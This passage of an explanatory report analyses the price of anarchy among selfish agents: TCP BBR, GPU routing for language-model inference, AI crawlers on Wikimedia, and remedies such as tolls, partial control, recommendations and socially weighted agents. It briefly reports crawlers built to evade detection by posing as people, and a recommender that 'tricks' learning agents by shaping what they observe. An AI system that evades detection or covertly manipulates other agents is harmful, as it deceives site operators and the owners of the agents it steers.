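In tests with ten senders, BBR's share of the link was most unfair when these swings occurred. Models that assume a steady state predicted the shares less accurately than a model that followed the swings. However, Sarpkaya and colleagues found that an older steady-state model was quite accurate for BBR's first version against a single competitor, while the model that followed the swings did poorly with large buffers and many senders. They ran that model for only nine simulated seconds, which may have been too short for it to converge.

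Neither model predicted the behaviour of BBR's third version well. *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua, 2026) compared this version with eight other algorithms on SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, using tests from six cities. The paper attributes the version's advantage to a better balance of fairness, packet loss and delay rather than to taking bandwidth aggressively. An equilibrium calculated for one version of an algorithm may therefore not hold after the next update.

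### Serving language models

*The Price of Anarchy in Disaggregated Inference* (Georgiou, 2026) comes closest to measuring the loss on AI hardware. A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time. Nvidia's Dynamo software can run these two stages on separate pools of GPUs. Georgiou tested it on three machines with eight B200 GPUs each, using models with 340 billion and 70 billion parameters. One worker, meaning a group of GPUs, processed all the prompts, and either two or five other workers generated the answers.

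Georgiou's index divides the total time that requests took by an estimate of the lowest total time a planner could have achieved by assigning them to workers in hindsight. The table shows how the index changed as the number of requests in progress rose.

| Model and answer workers | 8 to 96 requests | 128 requests | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 billion, two workers | about 19 | 28 | 284 |
| 70 billion, two workers | 6 to 8 | 18 | 199 |
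| 70 billion, five workers | about 15 | 57 | 309 |

The system saturated somewhere between 96 and 128 requests in progress. For the larger model, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least half a second for their first token at 96, and at least 16 seconds at 128.

The formula for the best possible time was not fitted to measured delays, and Georgiou warns that an index of 19 does not mean the system is 19 times worse than optimal. The index was 84 with just one request in progress, even though that request had no others to compete with. The formula also uses the same constants for every model, so a slower model may score higher even if the router does equally well.

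A separate calculation suggests that the choice of worker hardly matters. Under the same cost formula, even random assignment came within about 10% of the estimated optimum when at least eight requests were in progress. Most of the index must therefore come from queueing and other delays that a different assignment would not remove. Georgiou likewise attributes the steep rise at saturation mainly to the single worker that processed prompts, since no way of distributing the answers could make up for a shortage of capacity there.

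The index is more useful for comparing two settings on the same system. Dynamo's router normally sends each request to the worker with the lowest estimated cost, favouring workers that already hold some of the prompt in memory. Georgiou added a controller that watches for long waits and then makes the choice partly random. In each test, the load jumped from 32 requests in progress to 128 for three minutes. The controller took about 50 to 60 seconds on average to react. During the busy period it had these effects, averaged over three runs:

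| Model and answer workers | Index | Wait for first token (slowest 1%) | Requests completed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 billion, two workers | 33 → 26 | 28 s → 6 s | 18.2 → 11.6 |
| 70 billion, two workers | 23 → 11 | 26 s → 3 s | not given |
| 70 billion, five workers | 66 → 22 | 8 s → 4 s | 50.9 → 44.3 |

The larger model's wait became shorter, but it also completed 36% fewer requests, and better routing may not fully explain the shorter wait. If 128 requests are always in progress and 11.6 finish per second, each must take 11 seconds on average. But after the controller reacted, nearly all requests received their first token within a second, and at the measured speed they should have finished within about seven seconds. The system was therefore probably handling fewer than 128 requests at a time, which would shorten waits under any routing rule.

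The "agents" in this study are GPU pools and requests inside one operator's system, and a central router makes the choices. Georgiou uses the price of anarchy to judge that router, and notes that requests are not strategic. Customers who share a cluster would act strategically, and might, for example, send dummy prompts to keep their own data in memory or request more capacity than they need. Georgiou leaves that case to future work.

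### Crawlers on open websites

Independently owned AI systems already compete for capacity on public websites. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for media downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to programs collecting images for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but accounted for at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On average, a bot page view caused about 3.4 times as much of that traffic as a human page view.

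The difference arises because people tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve cheaply from copies stored near the reader, while crawlers also fetch large numbers of obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres. The crawlers' owners don't pay the cost of serving those pages, so they have little reason to limit their requests.

That is a clear case of agents pushing a cost onto others, but it isn't enough to calculate a price of anarchy. Suppose ten companies each download the same file. If one copy could have served them all, the site's cost is ten times what a planner would allow. If each company needs its own up-to-date copy and values it at more than the download costs, the same traffic may be optimal. Wikimedia's bandwidth figures would be identical in both cases. To calculate the ratio, we would have to estimate what the downloads are worth and how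 much the extra load harms Wikimedia and its readers.

The record of behaviour is also incomplete, because some bots pose as people. In October 2025, Wikimedia said that much of the unusually high traffic in May and June came from bots built to evade detection. After correcting for them, it found that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year.

### No measurement for independent AI agents

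No published study appears to have measured the price of anarchy for independently owned AI agents in deployment. The auctions among 110 language models used simulated bidders, Georgiou studied a single operator's system, and the crawler figures have no optimum to compare with.

An upper bound would be easier to obtain than the ratio itself. A company that serves many customers' agents could copy the Singapore method and divide the delays in its logs by the delays the same requests would have had on an idle system. It would not need to know anyone's goals or estimate how delay rises with load. On a lightly loaded system, the result would be close to 1, which would rule out a large loss. Near capacity, the result would be high whether the cause was selfish agents or too few servers.

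## What reduces the loss?

Adding capacity remedies delays caused by a shortage of servers. If the delays come from selfish choices, an operator can keep some capacity spare, remove a harmful link, enter its own bidder in an auction or give each agent a private random number. It can also influence the agents' choices more directly by charging agents, choosing for some of them, advising them or making them less selfish.

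### Charging for delay

A marginal-cost toll charges each agent for the delay it causes others. If a server takes c(x) seconds at load x, a little extra load slows each of the x units already there at the rate c′(x), so the toll is

x·c′(x)

In the first two-server example, the fast server takes x seconds, so c′(x) is 1 and the toll is x. Under the planner's split x is 1/2, so the operator charges the equivalent of half a second. An agent on the fast server then bears a cost of x + 1/2, which equals the one second on the slow server when x = 1/2. The average wait falls from 1 second to the optimal 3/4. (The social cost here leaves out the tolls.)

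The agents gain nothing from this toll unless the operator returns the money. Half of them wait half a second and pay a toll equivalent to another half second, while the others wait a full second and pay nothing. The operator collects the whole saving as revenue.

On the 18-agent network, every agent crosses the bridge when it is free, and each bears a cost of 360. If the operator charges a toll of 105, only two agents cross. Those two bear 305 each, including the toll, and the other 16 bear 310 each. The average travel cost, excluding the toll, falls to 297.8, the lowest a planner could achieve. Every agent is better off, even if the operator keeps the money.

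Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, credit Beckmann and co-authors with showing that marginal-cost tolls make the equilibrium optimal when agents are very small and all put the same monetary value on time. Cole and co-authors later showed that tolls can also make the equilibrium optimal when agents value time differently, if all agents share one origin and one destination.

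### What the operator must know

To set the toll, an operator has to know how steeply delay rises with load, and it may not be able to learn this from records of an equilibrium. In the earlier example, where delays of x and x⁴ fit the same records, the right toll is 1/2 for x and 4/5 for x⁴. Choosing the wrong one of these two tolls still reduces the average wait, which is 1 second without a toll. If the operator charges 1/2 and the delay is really x⁴, the average wait is 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.465 at the optimum. If it charges 4/5 and the delay is really x, the average wait is 0.84 seconds.

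An error in converting seconds into money can even eliminate the whole benefit of charging. Suppose the operator believes a second is worth $1 to every agent and charges 50 cents to use the fast server. If a second is worth only 40 cents, nobody will pay 50 cents to save at most one second. The fast server stands idle and everyone waits a full second, as they would with no charge.

An operator might estimate such values from past choices. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) fits users' preferences to real routing data for language models, assuming that users of the same app have similar preferences. The provider in that model sets prices to raise its own profit, but an operator trying to reduce delay would need much the same estimates.

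A toll that changes with the load can also destabilise learning agents. When delay is proportional to load, the marginal-cost toll equals the delay, so an agent's total cost rises twice as fast with load. In the earlier model with two identical servers and a learning step of 10%, agents began to oscillate once the delay on a server carrying every agent reached 38 seconds. The oscillation would start at 19 seconds if the operator recalculated the toll every round, a problem that a fixed toll avoids.

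### Tolls for large agents

Marginal-cost tolls lose their guarantee when each agent accounts for a noticeable share of the load. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) calculates the price of anarchy under several kinds of toll. Local tolls depend only on a server's own latency function, while global tolls can also depend on the other servers and on which of them each agent can use.

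| Toll | Affine delays | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 267.6 |
| Marginal-cost | 3.00 | 13.00 | 391.0 |
| Best fixed local toll | 2.15 | 5.33 | 89.4 |
| Best local toll that varies with load | 2.012 | 5.10 | 55.5 |
| Global toll | 2 | 5 | 52 |

The marginal-cost toll makes the worst case worse than having no toll. It guarantees that the planner's assignment is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, but it can also turn a bad assignment that agents would otherwise leave into an equilibrium.

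The other tolls do much better, and the local ones come close to the global one. For affine delays, an operator that sets each server's toll using only measurements of that server gets a guarantee less than 1% worse than the global toll's. A local toll can't bring the guarantee below 2.012 because identical servers all get the same toll schedule, and some games on identical servers have a bad equilibrium that remains an equilibrium under any such schedule.

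*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) proves that it is NP-hard to find an assignment guaranteed to be closer to the optimum than the figures for global tolls. No efficient algorithm is therefore likely to improve on those figures, even with full control over every agent. An operator with limited computing time can thus get as good a worst-case guarantee by charging agents as by commanding them.

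To find the guaranteed factor, take a server's expected total delay when its number of jobs follows a Poisson distribution with mean x, and divide it by the total delay when the server has exactly x jobs. The factor is the largest value this ratio can take. For example, if delay equals load, total delay is the square of the number of jobs. With x = 1, the total delay is 1 for exactly one job and the expected total delay is 2, which gives a factor of 2. To set the tolls, the operator solves a version of the planner's problem that allows fractions of an agent and uses the Poisson expected delay for each server, then calculates the tolls from the solution.

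These are worst cases, and many systems should do better. If congestion makes up at most a share q of the delay on a server with one job, the factor for affine delays is 1 + q. For agents calling a distant data centre, q might be 10%, which gives a factor of 1.1. The guarantees also cover no-regret agents, as long as the cost they learn from includes the toll.

### Controlling part of the traffic

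An operator may be able to assign some jobs itself, such as its own background work, while customers' agents choose for themselves. In Stackelberg routing, the operator routes a share α of the traffic first, and the remaining agents then respond selfishly.

In the two-server example, the operator should send its jobs to the slow server, where no selfish agent would go. If the operator controls a fraction α of the traffic, the average wait is then (1 − α)² + α seconds, for α up to 1/2. The average falls from 1 second to 0.81 when the operator controls a quarter of the traffic, and to the optimum of 0.75 when it controls half.

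Roughgarden generalised this into a strategy called largest latency first. The operator calculates the planner's assignment, ranks the servers by their delay under it, and fills them with its own jobs, slowest first, until it has none left. For parallel servers, Roughgarden proved that the price of anarchy is then at most 1/α for any latency functions, and at most 4/(3 + α) for affine ones. If the operator controls a tenth of the traffic (α = 0.1), the first bound is 10. If it controls half, the bounds are 2 for any latency functions and 1.14 for affine ones. With no control and arbitrary latency functions, there is no bound. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for parallel servers with linear delays.

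The network's layout doesn't affect the 4/3 bound, but it matters a great deal here. Swamy proved a bound of 1 + 1/α for series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination. For general networks, Bonifaci and colleagues proved that no bound exists, whatever share below 100% the operator controls. They constructed networks on which the ratio grows in proportion to the network's size under every strategy. In the construction with many origins and destinations, any group the operator doesn't fully control has a selfish reason to use links that slow other groups down. The operator can't fully control every group, so the damage adds up as groups are added.

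Partial control still reduces the hardware an operator needs. For servers that behave like standard queues, Bonifaci and colleagues show that an operator controlling a share α of the traffic can match the original optimum without doubling every capacity. It needs to multiply capacities by only

1 + √(1 − α)

This is 1.71 for half the traffic and 1.5 for three quarters. The saving is modest until the operator controls nearly everything.

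The controlled jobs also have to use the slow server. In the two-server example with α = 1/2, they wait twice as long as the selfish jobs, so any customer whose agent was in the controlled half would want to withdraw it. The method therefore suits an operator's own low-priority jobs better than paying customers' jobs.

*Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies the idea to a group of language models. Its scheme, SRLA, treats the models as nodes in a network, where a node's latency combines its prediction errors with congestion. According to the abstract, fixing a layout of parallel paths through Stackelberg routing bounds the price of anarchy by a constant, but the abstract doesn't give the constant or mention any experiments. Parallel paths are a sensible choice because Roughgarden's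 guarantee holds for them, and general networks have no such guarantee.

Wang and colleagues also present the bound as a safety property, arguing that it limits how much harm one misbehaving or compromised model can do. But a price-of-anarchy bound normally assumes that every agent is trying to minimise its own cost, and a compromised model may be pursuing something else. Unless the proof covers arbitrary behaviour by some of the models, the bound on total cost wouldn't apply in that case.

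### Recommending a route

Recommendations require neither payments nor control over agents, but agents can ignore them. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, tested them on a network like Braess's. At equilibrium, every agent crosses the bridge between the two original routes and travels for 2 units of time, whereas at the optimum, half the agents use each original route and all of them travel for 1.5 units.

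There were between 100 and 900 agents, all Q-learners. In every round, the recommender sent each agent one signal from a fixed set of between 3 and 93. The signals had no built-in meaning. Each agent estimated every route's value separately for each signal, and usually took the route with the highest estimate for the signal it had just received.

The recommender could see all these estimates. If an agent's table favoured the upper route under signal 12, the recommender could send signal 12 to steer it that way. It also chose signals to shape what the agent learned, making crossing seem worse than it was. Sending an agent the same signal every time would achieve nothing, since the agent would learn as if there were no signals.

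More signals give the recommender more chances to find one that favours the route it wants. If each signal independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with 3 signals and 99% with 93.

Carissimo and colleagues ran each setting 40 times for 10,000 rounds, while the agents gradually stopped exploring. With 3 signals, the recommender did about as well as no recommendations, though the agents settled slightly faster. With 93 signals, the agents ended up very close to the optimum in both small and large groups. Random signals gave the worst results, and with 3 random signals the agents converged to the equilibrium where everyone crosses.

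A selfish agent that understood the network would ignore the recommendations, because at the optimum either old route takes 1.5 units of time and the route over the bridge takes only 1. The recommender succeeds only because it keeps the agents from learning about the faster route. Carissimo and colleagues describe this as "tricking" the learners, and point out that the same method could steer them towards any other goal.

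They also suspect that no-regret agents can't be steered this way. They must be right on this network, because an agent on the upper route that crossed instead would save time equal to the share of agents on that route, and the same is true of the lower route. Average regret can therefore approach zero only if both shares do, so nearly everyone must cross. More generally, Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that when agents are very small, any system of recommendations they would willingly follow leads only to a Nash equilibrium.

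Recommendations can still serve a more modest purpose, which is to choose among equilibria when there are several. For the nine agents that all crowded onto the larger of two servers, a recommender could have told seven named agents to use that server and the other two to use the smaller one. This would have filled every place, and no agent could have gained by disobeying. *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, by Liu, Riemer and colleagues, trains a mediator for this kind of problem. The mediator learns only from the group's welfare and has no access to the agents' internals, which removes the least realistic assumption in the Braess experiment. Language-model agents did better with the mediator in classical matrix games, but these games are much smaller than a real server pool.

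### Giving weight to the group

Developers can also change what an agent tries to achieve. In *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) propose that each agent should maximise

(1 − λ)·(own payoff) + λ·(average payoff of the group)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The method needs no retraining, because the agent applies the formula to a list of possible actions at the moment it chooses.

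They analyse n agents that share a resource of capacity C. An agent's payoff is the amount it requests, minus an equal share of a penalty of β for every unit by which total requests exceed C. Suppose five agents share 20 units and β is 1.6. Once the resource is overloaded, an agent that requests one more unit gains 1 and pays 1.6/5 = 0.32 of the penalty, so it comes out 0.68 ahead. The group gains 1 and loses 1.6, so the average payoff falls by 0.12. The agent stops asking for more when the second effect outweighs the first, which requires

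λ ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1)

or 0.85 in this case. If β is 3, the threshold is 0.5.

A threshold of 0.85 means an agent must give far more weight to the group's average payoff than to its own. The threshold rises with the size of the group, reaching 0.994 for 100 agents and β = 1.6. It is this high largely because the formula uses the average, and one agent's effect on an average shrinks as the group grows. If the formula used the group's total payoff instead, the threshold for 100 agents would be 0.62.

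Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the rule with five small language models, including Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B, in groups of five agents over 20 rounds. They raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Overload was frequent at low values and dropped sharply as λ approached 0.85, although more gradually with some models. Welfare rose over the same range, so the agents had not simply stopped using the resource. With Phi and β = 3, the resource was always overloaded below λ = 0.5 and stable at 0.5 and above.

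The match with the theory is less informative than it seems, because the language models only proposed requests, and a formula scored the proposals and picked the winner. The experiment confirms that the scoring rule works when agents follow it, but it doesn't test whether a language model told to care about the group would show the same restraint. In the earlier experiment where five agents shared a server, putting that kind of instruction in the prompt was only partly effective. The scoring rule also differed slightly from the theorem, because an agent's private score was the size of its request and left out its share of the penalty.

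Each owner also has a reason to set λ to zero. If the other four agents hold back, a selfish agent gains 0.68 for every unit it takes beyond capacity, and each of the others loses 0.32. A company that runs all five agents can set λ as it likes, but five companies with one agent each would need an agreement and a way to check that everyone kept it.

### When altruism backfires

With very small agents, some concern for others reliably helps. In the two-server example, suppose each agent counts half of the delay it causes others. It then acts as if the fast server took 1.5x seconds, so two thirds of the agents use it and the average wait is 0.78 seconds, which removes almost 90% of the loss. More generally, suppose every agent gives the average delay a weight of at least β and its own delay the rest. Bonifaci and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Kempe that the price of anarchy is then at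 most 1/β on any network, under a mild condition on the delays.

That guarantee no longer holds if even a small share of the traffic is entirely selfish. An operator who controlled only the altruists' traffic could have chosen the same routes, and on general networks no strategy available to such an operator guarantees a bound on the loss.

Altruism can do harm when agents are large, as Caragiannis and co-authors showed in 2010 and Chen and co-authors in 2014. The earlier circle of three agents shows why, with each H server now taking 2 seconds per job instead of 1. When all three agents use their home servers, G and H, each task takes 1 + 2 = 3 seconds, for a total of 9. When each agent instead uses the other two agents' H servers and the next agent's G server, each task takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 seconds, for a total of 27.

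A selfish agent would leave the second arrangement. At home it would be the third job on H and the second on G, so its task would take 6 + 2 = 8 seconds instead of 9. The others would then gain by going home too, and the total would fall to 9.

An altruistic agent also considers the other two. Moving to its own servers would add 5 seconds to their tasks, while leaving the servers it now uses would save them 4. The others' net loss of 1 second cancels the agent's own gain, so it stays where it is. The same reasoning keeps all three agents off their own servers, and the total remains three times the optimum.

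If each agent counts a fraction α of the delay it causes others, the proof of the 5/2 bound gives a price of anarchy of

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

for affine delays. This rises steadily from 2.5 for selfish agents to 2.8 at α = 1/2 and 3 for full altruists, and versions of the circle attain it at every value of α. The figure of 3 is the same as for marginal-cost tolls because such a toll makes an agent count exactly the same delays.

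These results are consistent with Mumcu and Yilmaz. Their game has one resource, and any agent that cuts its request during an overload raises welfare immediately. In the circle, the first agent to move makes things worse for the others, and the benefit comes only when they follow. Agents that consider one move at a time miss that benefit, however much they care about each other. A message telling all three to go home together would solve the problem, and fully altruistic agents would have no reason to ignore it.

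### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Information | Authority | Agreement among owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolls | How delay rises with load, and what time is worth to agents | Power to charge every user | Not needed |
| Partial control | All latency functions and the total traffic | Power to place a share of the jobs | Needed if customers' jobs get the slow servers |
| Recommending an equilibrium | Capacities and the number of agents | None | Not needed, since obeying pays |
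| Steering against agents' interests | Every agent's internal estimates | Power to choose what agents observe | Informed owners would refuse |
| Weight on the group | An estimate of the harm from overload | Power to set agents' goals | Needed if there is more than one owner |

For agents with different owners, tolls are the strongest of these remedies. They work even when agents remain entirely selfish, and an operator that already bills for compute has the authority to charge them. The local version requires only each server's latency function and a rough value for time. When a few large agents dominate, however, its guarantee of 2.012 is still far from the optimum, and the operator has to avoid the marginal-cost formula, although it is the natural one to try.

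Within one company the order changes, because the company can set its agents' goals directly and doesn't need to charge them. Making each agent give some weight to the group therefore takes almost no effort. This works best when the agents share a single resource. Where jobs use several servers at once, the company would do better to assign the jobs centrally, or at least to tell its agents which arrangement to aim for.
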